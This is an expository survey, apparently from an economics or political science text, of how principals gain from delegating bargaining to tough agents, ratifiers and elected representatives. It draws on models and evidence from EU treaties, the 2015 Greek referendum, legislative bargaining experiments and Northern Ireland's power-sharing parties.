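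American car dealers, for example, usually paid salesmen 25–30% of the profit over the invoice price, although manufacturers refunded 2–3% of that price, and often more, when a car was sold. With an invoice price of $30,000 and a 3% refund, a car costs the dealer $29,100. An offer of $29,500 would earn the dealer $400 but leave the salesman without a commission, so the salesman turns it down. The dealer also has a reason not to make exceptions, because a reputation for standing by the salesman's contract helps with later customers.

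A delegate may also know more than the principal. Kosterina (2021), in *Delegated Bargaining*, models a president who can send a diplomat who knows more than she does about what a treaty would cost their country. Suppose the treaty on offer is worth 50 and is equally likely to cost 20 or 80 to carry out. A president who signs without knowing the cost gains nothing on average. A diplomat who knows the cost signs only when it is 20, which gives an average gain of 15. This gain comes from the diplomat's information, so the president would get it even if the diplomat were no tougher than she is.

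In Kosterina's model the foreign government makes all the offers, and the president decides in every round whether to send a diplomat or negotiate herself. The diplomat gains only from deals he makes himself, and at the same stage of the talks he accepts worse terms than she would. Some equilibria involve long delays, because the foreign government may prefer to wait for the president to take over. She gains from using the diplomat only at the start, and would do better if she could commit to leaving the talks to him for good. In the equilibria with delay, the foreign government does better the more closely the diplomat's interests match the president's, which is another reason to send someone whose interests differ from hers.

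Kosterina sees this pattern in the talks over Iran's nuclear programme. The talks made little progress while Iran's negotiators were close to the Supreme Leader, but led to a deal in 2015 after a new president, Hassan Rouhani, and his foreign minister, Javad Zarif, took over. The model fits these events, but simpler explanations, such as pressure from sanctions, would too.

### An elected hawk and an envoy with a telephone

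An elected hawk comes close to meeting both conditions. Foreign governments can study his votes and speeches over many years, and his views are his mandate. They may still misjudge him, since politicians who rejected every treaty while in opposition sometimes sign one in office. But an opponent can make a generous offer without being certain that the delegate is tough. In the ultimatum game he had to be more than 80% sure, because a generous offer left him with only $1. If it had left him with $3, he would have made it once he was more than 40% sure.

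A fixed term makes the mandate hard to revoke. Voters who would accept a modest offer once it was made can't order the hawk to take it, and they usually can't replace him before the next election. But if he wants to be re-elected, he may do what they want before then. The opponent can also wait for him to leave, so a hawk with four years left in office is more convincing than one with four months.

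An envoy meets neither condition if his instructions are secret and he can phone his minister to have them changed. He can say that his instructions forbid any concession, but an envoy who was allowed to make concessions would say the same. If he shows the other side his instructions, they can suggest that he phone and ask for new ones.

His government may still keep some advantage if getting new instructions takes time. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2001) studies a seller whose intermediary can break off talks with a buyer to renegotiate his contract. Because this causes a delay, some of the commitment survives, and the seller always gains from delegation if the players are patient enough. Needing a cabinet meeting to change the instructions would preserve much more of the commitment than needing a five-minute call to a minister. The minister may also refuse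 to relax the instructions if she suspects that the envoy is understating the other side's offer, though the other side can remove that doubt by making its offer public.

The government could also send someone well known for being stubborn, so the other side can learn the mandate from his past negotiations. The minister can still replace him, but this takes longer than a phone call and is much harder to do quietly.

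## Ratification at home and the claim that tied hands help

An envoy has a poor excuse for refusing a concession if his minister can relax his instructions over the phone. A parliament that must approve the treaty gives him a better one, because neither he nor the minister can promise its votes. Schelling observed that American negotiators have a firm position when the law limits what they may offer. Political scientists now call the idea that such limits help a negotiator the Schelling conjecture. Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) gives the best-known account of how this works.

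Putnam divides a negotiation into two levels. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, people on each side decide whether to ratify it. They can only say yes or no, because any amendment would reopen the talks. Ratification need not involve a formal vote. For example, if a government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has in effect failed. A side's win-set is the set of agreements that the people who ratify at home would accept.

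Putnam argues that larger win-sets make agreement more likely, because a deal has to lie in both sides' win-sets. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one capital or the other rejected them for domestic reasons. Putnam also argues that a side with a smaller win-set can get better terms. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

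### How a veto changes the split

Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing 100 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Left to themselves, their negotiators would split it equally. But if A's parliament will reject anything less than 60, A gets 60, because B's negotiator prefers 40 to nothing. A still gets 60 if B's parliament insists on at least 30, since B's share of 40 is enough to satisfy it. If B's parliament insists on 50, there is no deal, even though both negotiators would have accepted an equal split, because the two parliaments together demand 110.

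This assumes that the negotiators move no further from an equal split than they have to. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* (Clark, Duchesne and Meunier, 2000) illustrates the argument by splitting the difference between the two sides' limits, as in the house sale. A could get anything from 60 to 100, so splitting the difference would give A 80. The veto helps A under both rules, but how much it helps depends on how the negotiators bargain.

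A veto differs from a tough delegate in that the negotiator herself may be moderate. Even if B knows that A's negotiator would gladly sign for 50, this doesn't help B, because A's parliament must also approve the deal. As Clark and colleagues point out, the outcome depends on how much the ratifiers will accept, not on how far their preferences are from the negotiator's. If the parliament insists on 60, A gets 60 whether its negotiator would have settled for 50 or for 20. Her own limit would matter only if she wanted more than the parliament, say 70.

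Voters who want a hard bargain could therefore elect either a hawkish president or a moderate president and a hawkish parliament. The moderate has more reason to look for a deal that the parliament will pass. A president who dislikes the deal can also block it. In 1919, perhaps 80% of the American public and the Senate favoured ratifying the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France were willing to accept. According to Putnam, President Woodrow Wilson blocked this version.

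### What makes a win-set small

People who ratify a deal have to choose between it and no deal, so those who would lose little if the talks failed are harder to satisfy. Putnam's example is that workers in two-income families should be readier to strike than sole earners. Ratification is also harder when it requires a two-thirds majority instead of a simple one, and easier when the government has strict party discipline. Power at home can be a disadvantage in talks abroad, because a dictator can hardly claim that parliament would reject a deal.

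Disagreement at home can make a win-set larger. Suppose there are two versions of a treaty, X and Y. If 45% of voters would accept only X, 45% would accept only Y, and 10% would accept either, both versions would pass with 55%. If instead 90% would accept only X and 10% would accept either, only X would pass, and the negotiator would have less room. Tied hands are most useful when people at home want the same thing and disagree only about how much they would risk to get it.

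Putnam's main case is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where Germany promised extra government spending and tax cuts worth 1% of its national product, and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant to the end but privately favoured the extra stimulus. A foreign government that hears a leader complain about his opponents at home can't tell whether he agrees with them.

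### When the other side is unsure

If everyone knew both win-sets, nobody would submit a treaty that was going to fail. Failed ratifications therefore suggest that negotiators misjudge what will pass, and at Bonn they were usually wrong about politics in the other countries. When a leader breaks a promise because he can't get it ratified, rather than by choice, Putnam calls it involuntary defection.

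Suppose B makes A a single offer, without knowing whether A's parliament needs 50 or 60. If B offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 50, it keeps 50 only if the parliament accepts. B should therefore offer 60 if it thinks the chance that the parliament needs 60 is more than 1 in 5. If that chance is 25%, A gets 60 even though 50 would probably have passed. If it is 15%, B offers 50 and keeps 42.5 on average, but the treaty fails 15% of the time.

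Keisuke Iida and several other theorists modelled such situations in the 1990s. In these models, according to *In View of Ratification* (Hug and König 2002), a negotiator generally has an advantage when the other side only partly knows her domestic constraint. But doubts about ratification also make her promises less valuable, and the other side may demand more in return. Ideally, she would convince the other side that the proposed deal will certainly pass and that one slightly worse for her side will not. Before the Bonn summit, President Jimmy Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Germany as part of a successful effort to persuade Schmidt that lifting oil price controls at once was politically impossible, but that lifting them by 1981 was feasible.

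### When both sides have ratifiers

Many early models gave only one side a domestic constraint, but Ahmer Tarar's 2001 model gives both sides one. When only A's parliament set a minimum, of 60, splitting the difference gave A 80 and B 20. If B's parliament also insists on 40, the only possible split is 60–40, which doubles B's share. A constraint can therefore be a useful defence against the other side's constraint.

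Hug and Schulz (2007), in *Referendums in the EU's constitution building process*, describe an extension of Tarar's model to three negotiators dividing something of value. Each negotiator can benefit from a constraint if the constraints are compatible, and whoever makes the first offer is likely to gain the most. If the negotiators are choosing a common policy instead, the only general result is that the first mover has an advantage. Whether a constraint helps then depends on the positions of the negotiators, the ratifiers and the existing policy.

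Theorists disagree about how common the advantage is. Clark and Duchesne found it under a fairly wide range of conditions. Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff used a different bargaining model and made a different assumption about what the players know, and they found it only under quite limited conditions. Thomas Hammond and Brandon Prins examined every possible arrangement of preferences in a simple two-level game and concluded that any result is possible.

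### Ratifiers who hold out for a better offer

In Putnam's account, ratifiers accept any deal they prefer to no deal. He mentions in a footnote that well-informed ratifiers might reject such a deal in the hope of a better one, and that this may explain Senator Henry Cabot Lodge's opposition to the Treaty of Versailles. Humphreys models this possibility in *Strategic Ratification*. Two negotiators take turns making offers, a ratifier must approve whatever they agree, and a rejection leads to another round. Everyone in the model prefers any deal to none, so a ratifier who behaved as Putnam assumes would make no difference.

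Suppose the negotiators are dividing a dollar, and each values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents now. Without a ratifier, the one who makes the first offer gives the other about 47 cents. Now suppose the second negotiator needs the approval of a ratifier who receives a small fixed fraction of his share and values a dollar in the next round at 95 cents. She would reject 47 cents, because her negotiator will get more when it is his turn to make an offer. The first negotiator therefore has to offer about 66 cents. If the ratifier's fraction were zero, she would have no reason to wait, and the offer would stay at 47 cents.

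So a ratifier can help a negotiator even if she would never rather have no deal, as long as she is patient and benefits when he does. Humphreys also finds that a negotiator gains from ratifiers who are more extreme than he is on the issue in dispute but share his view on matters where the two negotiators agree. If his ratifiers want something else on those matters, the other side can win them over with concessions that do nothing for him. But when both negotiators are very impatient and the gains are hard to divide, satisfying the ratifier can leave both worse off.

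### Evidence from European treaties

European Union treaties are a good test of these theories because governments negotiate the same text under different ratification rules. Hug and König studied the talks among 15 governments that led to the Treaty of Amsterdam in 1997. Their study covers 79 issues and uses the European Parliament's record of each government's position. To estimate what national parliaments would accept, they used opinion polls of each party's supporters and worked out which party's votes would decide ratification. In the Netherlands, for example, both chambers had to approve the treaty by a simple majority, so the deciding party was the more sceptical of the two chambers' median parties.

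The governments dropped 39 of the 79 issues. In one group of nine proposals for new common policies, 14 governments preferred the existing situation, and the governments dropped eight of the nine. Hug and König measured each government's gain by how much closer the final treaty was to its position than the draft had been, counting at most one point per issue. Denmark gained 31.5 points and Germany 14.75, although their governments had wanted fairly similar things.

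Parliaments seem to explain part of the variation. A government gained about 5.7 points for every issue area in which only the decisive party in parliament preferred the status quo, 5.9 for every area in which only the government did, and 11.6 for every area in which both did. The last figure is the sum of the other two, so a sceptical parliament helped a government about as much when the government agreed with it as when it did not. This fits Putnam's second claim well, but the estimates rest on only 15 countries and treat every issue as equally important. Dropping a proposal also brings the treaty closer to the governments that opposed it, whatever the reason for dropping it.

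In *Bringing Parliaments Back In* (2004), König and Slapin examined the same negotiations but added institutional and procedural issues, such as how the EU's governments should vote. They found that a hawkish parliament helped most when the government wanted further integration, but less than the average government did. Governments much keener on integration than their parliaments did poorly. Denmark's position was the closest to the final treaty on both kinds of issue. Denmark also had an unusually strict ratification rule, which required approval by either five-sixths of parliament or a referendum, and its voters had rejected the previous EU treaty in 1992.

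Being close to the outcome doesn't prove a country had power, though, because it may have wanted what most others would accept. König and Slapin's bargaining model also assumes part of the answer, because it treats domestic constraints as patience. In the model, Finland, with constraints in five of six areas, is very patient, while a country with none accepts the first offer it gets. On institutional issues, the model implies that Britain would have accepted whatever the European Parliament proposed, which König and Slapin themselves call unlikely.

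*Referendums in the EU's constitution building process* tests a more visible constraint. Of the 25 countries negotiating an EU constitution, nine had planned a referendum before the talks ended in June 2004. France announced one a month later, too late to affect the text. On the six issues that changed in the last phase, the nine countries gained 1.11 points on average and the other 16 gained 0.94. The standard error is about 0.9 points, so this difference is almost no evidence either way on whether planning a referendum helped.

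The theory predicts that a referendum will help only if voters might reject the treaty. Hug and Schulz found that, among the nine countries, those with more sceptical voters gained more, while there was little sign of this among the other 16. But the difference between the two groups was again smaller than its standard error. On the issues that mattered most to each government, sceptical voters were an advantage with or without a referendum. When Hug and Schulz instead measured how far the treaty as a whole had moved towards each government's position in this phase, the pattern disappeared. The referendums did support Putnam's first claim, because French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution and it never came into force.

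The Schelling conjecture does no better at predicting ordinary EU decisions. *Nash versus Schelling* (Bailer and Schneider 2006) compared the standard Nash bargaining model with several versions that gave more power to governments under domestic constraints. These versions did not predict outcomes much better. The best one combined institutional constraints with ideological differences, while those based only on ideology or on governments' threats were rather inaccurate. One case was a chocolate law that Belgium and France, under pressure from their chocolate makers, delayed for many years. The EU still eventually allowed chocolate containing vegetable fats other than cocoa butter, although these had to come from developing countries.

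Clark and colleagues argue that Europe's complicated institutions help explain why it often does well in trade talks with the United States. Even in the 1960s, when the common market had only six members and depended on American protection, it came out ahead in the Kennedy Round of trade talks. But Europe may also have done well because it cared more about the issues in dispute, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart from only a few rounds of talks.

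### The Greek referendum of 2015

The Greek bailout referendum is a harder case for the conjecture. In June 2015, Greece was running out of money, and its creditors offered further loans in return for spending cuts, tax rises and reforms. The prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, called a referendum on the offer and urged Greeks to vote No, arguing that this would strengthen his negotiating position. The European Central Bank refused to increase its emergency lending to Greek banks, and the government closed them and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, 61% voted No. Eight days later, Tsipras accepted terms that were in many ways harsher than the offer voters had rejected, including the transfer of state assets to a fund meant to raise €50 billion.

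If the vote had reduced Greece's win-set, the creditors should have had to offer more or let the talks fail. But the vote asked Greeks about one particular offer, and most of them also wanted to keep the euro. The No result therefore didn't show that they would reject a similar deal if the alternative was leaving the currency. The result also left Tsipras free to sign. The Greek parliament had to pass the first measures, and it did so with 229 of 300 votes, many from opposition parties.

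Meanwhile, failure would now hurt Greece more, because its banks were shut. The creditors also needed ratification at home. The German parliament and several others had to approve new loans, and many of their members were tired of lending to Greece. In terms of the earlier example, Greek voters had refused 50, but the creditors believed that Greece would accept 40 rather than get nothing, and that their own parliaments would not pay much more.

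Greece may still have gained something. The new programme required a budget surplus, before interest payments, of 0.5% of GDP in 2016, compared with 2% in the June offer, and it provided loans for three years. But the economy had deteriorated so much that the creditors would probably have had to lower the target anyway. The case is good evidence that a leader can't tie his hands just by showing that voters dislike an offer. It is weaker evidence about real vetoes, because Tsipras never faced one.

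### Do governments tie their own hands?

Most of the constraints in the Amsterdam studies came from constitutions that existed before the talks began. Whether leaders gain by creating new constraints is a separate question. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a collection of case studies that Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson, examined how leaders handled the two levels. Hug and König conclude that the cases give hardly any general support to the simple version of Putnam's hypothesis, perhaps because the effect of a constraint depends heavily on what each party wants.

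Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, the first chapter of a book on tied hands, argues that states usually avoid tying their hands when they make commitments to go to war. A binding commitment may drag them into a war they don't want, so they prefer to keep a way out, even if this makes their threats less credible. According to Reiter, every alliance treaty since 1945 contains flexible language that lets members decide how to respond to an attack. To make a threat more credible, states are more likely to sink costs, or spend resources before anyone challenges them. For example, a government might build expensive defences on an ally's territory and still be free to stay out of a war.

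This contradicts James Fearon's influential argument that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands to sinking costs, even though tying their hands increases the risk of war. Reiter accepts that tied hands can work, and thinks leaders avoid them partly for that reason. He also limits his argument to commitments to fight, where a mistake can be catastrophic. A government that ties its hands in talks over fishing quotas risks only a year without an agreement, so it may be much more willing to take that risk.

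## Choosing representatives to win shares in legislatures, federations and power-sharing governments

A member of a legislature can sometimes get more simply by wanting more, unlike a negotiator who gets more because she can't accept less. If one budget pays for roads in every district, a member who is keen on roads may get more of them for her district without threatening to block anything, and voters elsewhere will help pay for them. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, argue that sharing costs in this way creates a conflict of interest between the citizens of different districts, and then between the representatives they elect.

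### Spending that other districts help to pay for

Suppose two districts split the total bill for local spending equally, and each values its own spending of g at 10 ln g, so every extra unit is worth a little less than the one before. If each spends 10, each gains 10 ln 10 − 10 = 13.03. They can't both do better, because any further unit would cost more than it is worth to the district that gets it.

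The districts' representatives decide on spending together and maximise their joint surplus. If one values local spending at a ln g₁ and the other at b ln g₂, they maximise

a ln g₁ + b ln g₂ − g₁ − g₂,

which gives g₁ = a and g₂ = b. A district whose representative has a valuation of 10 therefore gets 10 units, and one whose representative has a valuation of 20 gets 20.

If only the first district elects someone with a valuation of 20, it gets 20 units and pays 15, half of the total bill of 30. Its voters gain 10 ln 20 − 15 = 14.96. The other district still gets 10 units, but it now pays 15 instead of 10, so its gain falls to 8.03. If both districts elect such representatives, each pays 20 and gains only 9.96.

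Neither district can improve on this alone. A district's voters gain 10 ln a − (a + b)/2, which is highest at a = 20 whatever b is, because they pay only half the price of what they get. The problem grows with the number of districts. With five, each pays a fifth of the bill and does best with a representative whose valuation is 50. If all five choose such a representative, each gets −10.88, compared with −1 if each spent a single unit.

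This differs from commitment, because nobody in the example makes a threat and there is no risk that the talks will fail. Schelling's house buyer would have paid more if he had sent an eager agent, but here the eager representative gets more, because his colleague counts his enthusiasm as a benefit when they add the joint surplus. Voters in the other district don't need to know whom the first has elected, since 20 is their best choice either way. The representatives do need to know each other's preferences, but they have plenty of time to learn them.

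This result depends on the representatives cooperating. Besley and Coate also consider legislatures in which one member, chosen at random, holds power and gives little or no weight to the others' wishes. A member with a valuation of 10 would then choose 20 units for his own district, because the district pays only half the cost. His voters therefore have no reason to elect someone who wants more spending than they do. If he must give the other district at least one unit, his own district gains 19.46 and the other loses 10.50, an average gain of 4.48. When legislators cooperate, voters elect big spenders and lose part of what cooperation would have gained them, but they still do better than in a legislature where the winner takes nearly everything.

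### When districts benefit from each other's spending

Roads and airports are also useful to people from elsewhere. Suppose spending in the other district makes up a share k of what voters value, where k runs from 0 to 1/2. Each district's spending is then a weighted average of the two representatives' valuations. Electing a bigger spender becomes less attractive because it also buys more for the neighbours. If the two districts are identical, each elects a representative whose valuation is 20[(1 − k)² + k²]. The table compares this result with the outcome when each district sets and pays for its own spending.

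| Share of benefit from the other district (k) | Valuation of the representative elected | Gain per district, shared budget | Gain per district, separate budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 9.96 | 13.03 |
| 1/4 | 12.5 | 12.76 | 12.65 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 13.03 | 11.09 |

Districts with separate budgets spend too little because they ignore the benefit to their neighbours, just as states may cut emissions too little when each acts separately. When districts share a budget, they elect people who spend too much. Besley and Coate conclude that identical districts should decide together only if the benefits to neighbours are large enough. An older theory by the economist Wallace Oates implied that identical districts never lose by deciding together, but it assumed that a central government would give every district the same amount, and it left out elections.

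Even fairly similar districts may elect extreme representatives with opposite biases. Suppose k is 1/2, so everyone cares equally about both districts. Voters in the first district have a valuation of 8, and those in the second have a valuation of 12. Each district's spending is then the average of the two representatives' valuations. The first district wants that average to be 8 and elects someone with a lower valuation to bring it down, while the second wants it to be 12 and elects someone with a higher valuation to push it up. This continues until the first has elected someone who sees no value in public spending and the second has elected someone with a valuation of 24. The average is then 12, as the second district wanted.

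How districts divide the costs can also reverse the bias. Suppose k is 1/4 and the representatives still decide together, but each district pays for its own spending. The best representative then has a valuation of about 8.3, lower than the voters' own 10, because the joint decision makes the district pay for benefits that go to its neighbour. Harstad cites a model by Robert Dur and Hein Roelfsema in which the bias can go either way, depending on the rules for sharing costs.

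Chari, Jones and Marimon (1997), in *The Economics of Split-Ticket Voting in Representative Democracies*, apply similar reasoning to the United States, where voters often choose a president from one party and a member of Congress from the other. Voters also tend to be unhappy with Congress as a whole but satisfied with their own representative. In the model, uniform taxes pay for spending whose benefits are concentrated in particular places. Voters therefore have good reason to elect a representative who will spend heavily on their own district and a president who will restrain spending overall. With a separately elected president, total spending is too high only if the president's powers are limited. It is also too high in a parliamentary system, which has no such president to restrain it.

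This fits the survey answers, but people may like their own representative for many other reasons, such as help with a lost pension cheque. Split tickets are also ambiguous, because a voter may simply prefer one party's candidate for president and the other's for Congress.

### Why majority rule can reverse the advice

Both districts had a say in the two-district example, but most legislatures need only a majority, whose members can leave the rest out. Chari and colleagues argue that voters choose representatives who value spending more than they do because such representatives are more likely to be in the winning coalition. In Harstad's model of bargaining over a joint project, districts must weigh this advantage against the better terms that a less eager delegate can get.

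One member of the legislature forms a coalition just large enough to pass a proposal. The coalition taxes everyone else as heavily as the rules allow and divides the proceeds and the gains from the project among its members. All of them except the one who formed the coalition gain the same amount by their own valuations, so those who value the project more pay more for it.

Suppose a district's voters value a project at 10, and each delegate in the coalition gets a gain of 5, measured by the delegate's own valuation. A delegate who values the project at 10 pays 5, so his voters gain 5. A sceptic who values it at 7 pays 2, and the voters gain 8. An enthusiast who values it at 13 pays 8, and they gain 2. If the rules require unanimity, every delegate is in the coalition, so the voters should send the sceptic.

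Under majority rule, suppose a district outside the coalition gets the project but pays a tax of 20, so its voters lose 10. The coalition prefers enthusiasts because they pay more. Suppose a sceptic has a 30% chance of joining the coalition, which gives the voters an expected payoff of −4.6. Someone who shares the voters' views has a 60% chance, for an expected payoff of −1, and an enthusiast has a 95% chance, for an expected payoff of 1.4. The voters should now send the enthusiast, although he is the worst bargainer.

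Harstad finds that districts choose more sceptical delegates as the required majority grows. A larger coalition has fewer outsiders to tax and more members to share the proceeds, so membership is worth less. A sceptic is also more likely to be included in a larger coalition, and his bargaining power is useful only if he is included. A high limit on taxes makes it more dangerous to be left out, which favours enthusiasts. If coalitions stay the same from one issue to the next, enthusiasm does little to get a delegate in, and sceptics become more attractive.

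This changes the economist Knut Wicksell's 1896 case for unanimity. In Harstad's model, unanimity would be best if voters decided directly, because a smaller majority would carry out too many projects at the minority's expense. But when voters elect delegates, unanimity gives them a reason to elect sceptics, who reject some worthwhile projects. The best rule therefore requires less than unanimity. Under that rule, delegates are still somewhat more sceptical than their voters, which offsets the majority's tendency to ignore other people's costs.

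Harstad suggests that the model may explain why observers see the European Union's Council of Ministers as more attached to the status quo than the European Commission or Parliament. The Council usually needs a large majority or unanimity, while the other two decide by simple majority. This is weak evidence for the model, since the Council consists of national ministers, who may be reluctant to give up powers to the EU whatever the voting rule. Ministers' duties at home could also limit the bias. A country that appoints a minister hostile to farm liberalisation because he will bargain well in Brussels also gets too little liberalisation at home. In the model, countries choose less biased ministers when those ministers make more of the decisions at home.

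### An experiment with costly partners

Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) tested the effect of the voting rule in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*. In their theory, three players divide 100, and one of them, chosen at random, proposes a split. If the proposal fails, there is a one-in-three chance that the talks end and each player gets a fixed disagreement payoff. Otherwise, a proposer is again chosen at random and the players try again.

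Suppose two players would get nothing if the talks ended and the third would get 50. Under unanimity, each can expect her disagreement payoff plus a third of the remaining 50, which gives the third player 66.7 and the others 16.7 each. Under majority rule, the third player would reject anything below 33.3, while the others would accept 25. When either of the others proposes, he therefore offers 25 to his counterpart and nothing to the third player. She gets something only when she proposes, which happens a third of the time, and then she keeps 75. On average she gets 25, compared with 37.5 for each of the others.

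Miller and colleagues recruited 240 students in Bilbao, half of whom played under each rule. Each group of three had 100 tokens to divide. In one version, every player had a disagreement payoff of 20. In the second, the payoffs were 0, 20 and 40, and in the third they were 0, 0 and 60. Agreement created a surplus of 40 in every version.

| Disagreement payoffs | Average earnings, unanimity | Average earnings, majority rule |
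|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 |
| 0, 0, 60 | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 |

The player with the most to fall back on earned the most under unanimity, but other players tended to leave her out under majority rule. In the last version, when a player with nothing to fall back on made the proposal, he offered tokens only to the other such player 59% of the time, and only to the player with a fallback of 60 6% of the time. Most of the remaining proposals included everyone. But being left out reduced earnings less than the theory predicts, partly because proposers treated their partners more generously. The disadvantage was statistically significant only for the player with a fallback of 60.

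Groups also took longer to agree under unanimity. In the two versions with unequal disagreement payoffs, 30% to 38% of first proposals passed under unanimity, compared with 78–79% under majority rule. Even with equal disagreement payoffs, only 46% passed. The most common proposal in that version gave the proposer 40 and the others 30 each, close to what the theory predicts, but it passed only 38% of the time.

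The students did not choose delegates, and a player with 60 received 60 tokens when the talks failed, whereas a principal who sends a tough delegate usually gains nothing from failure. If every deal divided all 100 tokens, the average earnings imply that about 58% of the games with failure payoffs of 0, 0 and 60 ended in a deal under unanimity and 87% under majority rule. Without the payments for failure, the player with 60 would have earned about 34 tokens under unanimity and 21 under majority rule. Under unanimity, the rule that favours toughness, a principal with nothing to fall back on would therefore have gained hardly anything over an equal split by sending someone who bargained like that player, and under majority rule she would have lost a lot.

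### When the legislature chooses a single policy

Legislators can't always pay each other. When they are choosing one policy on a line, such as a tax rate, the result applies to everyone, but each representative still affects what the others can pass. *Strategic Voting and Conservatism in Legislative Elections* (Klumpp, 2010) found that this can lead voters to prefer a cautious representative when a randomly chosen member makes the only proposal and the existing policy stays if it fails.

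Suppose the existing policy is at 0 and three districts have median voters at 1, 5 and 20. If each district elects someone who shares its median voter's views, the representative at 5 has the deciding vote and accepts anything up to 10, which is as far from 5 as the existing policy is. The legislator at 20 would propose 10. If each legislator is equally likely to make the proposal, the possible outcomes are 1, 5 and 10, which are on average 3 away from what the median voter in the middle district wants. If she elects someone at 2.5 instead, he accepts nothing above 5, so the outcomes are 1, 2.5 and 5, and the average distance falls to about 2.2. Each step her representative moves toward 0 takes his own proposal one step further from what she wants, but brings the proposal of the legislator at 20 two steps closer.

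This works only if the districts differ enough. If the other two medians were at 4 and 7, every legislator could pass his own ideal policy, and the voter at 5 would lose by choosing a more cautious representative. Klumpp finds that the incentive can also leave a majority of voters in every district worse off than they would be with a different legislature, which no district can bring about alone.

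Gibbs and Judd (2025), in *Representation in Collective Policymaking*, study longer negotiations, in which legislators keep making proposals until a majority accepts one, and everyone prefers any deal to none. They find that voters or party leaders never strictly prefer a representative more extreme than themselves, and that many prefer one closer to the middle. This is because the legislator in the middle compares each proposal with what she can expect if she waits. When a moderate may make the next proposal, waiting is less risky for her, so she can reject more extreme offers now.

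In the simplest case, the middle legislator's ideal point is at 0 and the principal's is at p. Extremists on the two sides make a share ρ of all proposals, divided equally between them, and the representative, at e, makes a share r. A deal is worth c minus the square of a person's distance from it, and waiting one round multiplies its value by δ. The extremists propose the furthest policies the middle legislator will accept, −b and b. She is indifferent between accepting b now and waiting when

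c − b² = δ(c − ρb² − re²).

A smaller e therefore reduces b. The principal's expected loss, leaving out a constant, is ρ(b² + p²) + r(e − p)². Substituting for b and setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives

e = (1 − δρ)p.

If the extremists make half the proposals and δ is 0.9, a principal at 4 should therefore send someone at 2.2. With c = 100 and a representative who makes a quarter of the proposals, this choice moves the furthest policy that can pass from about 5.0 to 4.5. This small change makes up for the representative proposing the wrong policy himself because it affects half of all proposals.

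If two opposing principals each have a seat to fill, both still choose someone closer to the middle. But the voting rule matters too. Gibbs and Judd contrast their result with a 2017 model by Kang, in which a proposal needs more than a simple majority and legislators get only one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Voters in that model never want someone more moderate than themselves, and may want someone more extreme whose vote is needed to pass anything.

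Voters can still end up with extreme members, because parties choose the candidates. Bos and Judd (2026), in *Electoral Competition into Collective Policymaking*, add two parties that compete for a seat in a legislature where each already has powerful extremists. A moderate winner limits what extremists on both sides can pass, while an extreme winner helps both. The party whose extremists have more power therefore has less reason to nominate a moderate, who would hold back its own allies. In districts near the centre, the party with the less powerful extremists nominates a more moderate candidate and is more likely to win.

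This could help explain why the American president's party lost House seats in 20 of the last 22 midterm elections. In a presidential year, the parties don't know whom a moderate in Congress will restrain. By the midterms they do, and the president's party has less to gain from nominating a moderate. But in Bos and Judd's model, districts that lean strongly towards one party favour it whoever is president, and giving extremists more power makes that party's candidates more extreme and even more likely to win. The model predicts midterm losses even if voters don't deliberately balance one party against the other, but lower turnout or disappointment with the president would also produce them.

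### Northern Ireland's tribune parties

In most models of majority rule, the winners can leave others out, but some power-sharing governments forbid this. Under Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement, the main parties share out ministries according to their seats in the Assembly, and important decisions need support from both unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Voters can therefore elect a hardliner without much risk that the other side will form a government without him. This is close to the unanimity case in Harstad's model and the experiment, where a partner whose agreement is hard to win does well.

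In the first Assembly, elected in 1998, the more moderate Ulster Unionist Party had 28 of the 108 seats and the moderate nationalist SDLP had 24. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which opposed the agreement, had 20, and Sinn Féin, which had close links to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), had 18. By 2007 the DUP had 36 seats and Sinn Féin had 28, while the Ulster Unionists had 18 and the SDLP had 16.

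Mitchell, Evans and O'Leary (2009), in *Extremist Outbidding in Ethnic Party Systems Is Not Inevitable*, attribute this to voters who wanted the strongest possible defender of their community inside the shared institutions, but also wanted those institutions to work. Many political scientists would instead expect it to result from outbidding, in which rival parties within an ethnic group compete by taking ever more extreme positions. Mitchell and his colleagues call the DUP and Sinn Féin "tribune" parties, after the officials who defended the common people of ancient Rome. A tribune party can be unyielding about national identity and still pragmatic about dividing jobs and money. In May 2007, the DUP's Ian Paisley and Sinn Féin's Martin McGuinness took office together at the head of the government.

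The timing fits strategic delegation well, since voters turned to tougher parties after the agreement had created a government in which both communities would have to bargain. If voters had become much more extreme, they would hardly have accepted the result in 2007. But the parties were changing too. By then the IRA had given up its weapons and Sinn Féin had accepted the police, so a moderate nationalist could have switched to Sinn Féin because it had moved closer to her views, rather than to get a tougher negotiator.

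*Ethnic outbidding and party modernization* gives another account of the DUP's success. It argues, with the DUP as its example, that a party can modernise while still outbidding its rivals, whereas theories of party modernisation hold that a party must give up religious and ethnic appeals to modernise. A party that gained votes through better organisation and a broader appeal could look just like one whose supporters chose it for its toughness.

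Researchers can narrow this down by surveying people about both what they want and which party they think defends their community best. If people with moderate views vote for the party they consider the strongest defender, this supports the tribune explanation. But people tend to think well of a party they already support, so their answers may be as much a result of their vote as a reason for it. A strong defender could also be useful for things besides bargaining, such as helping constituents with housing.

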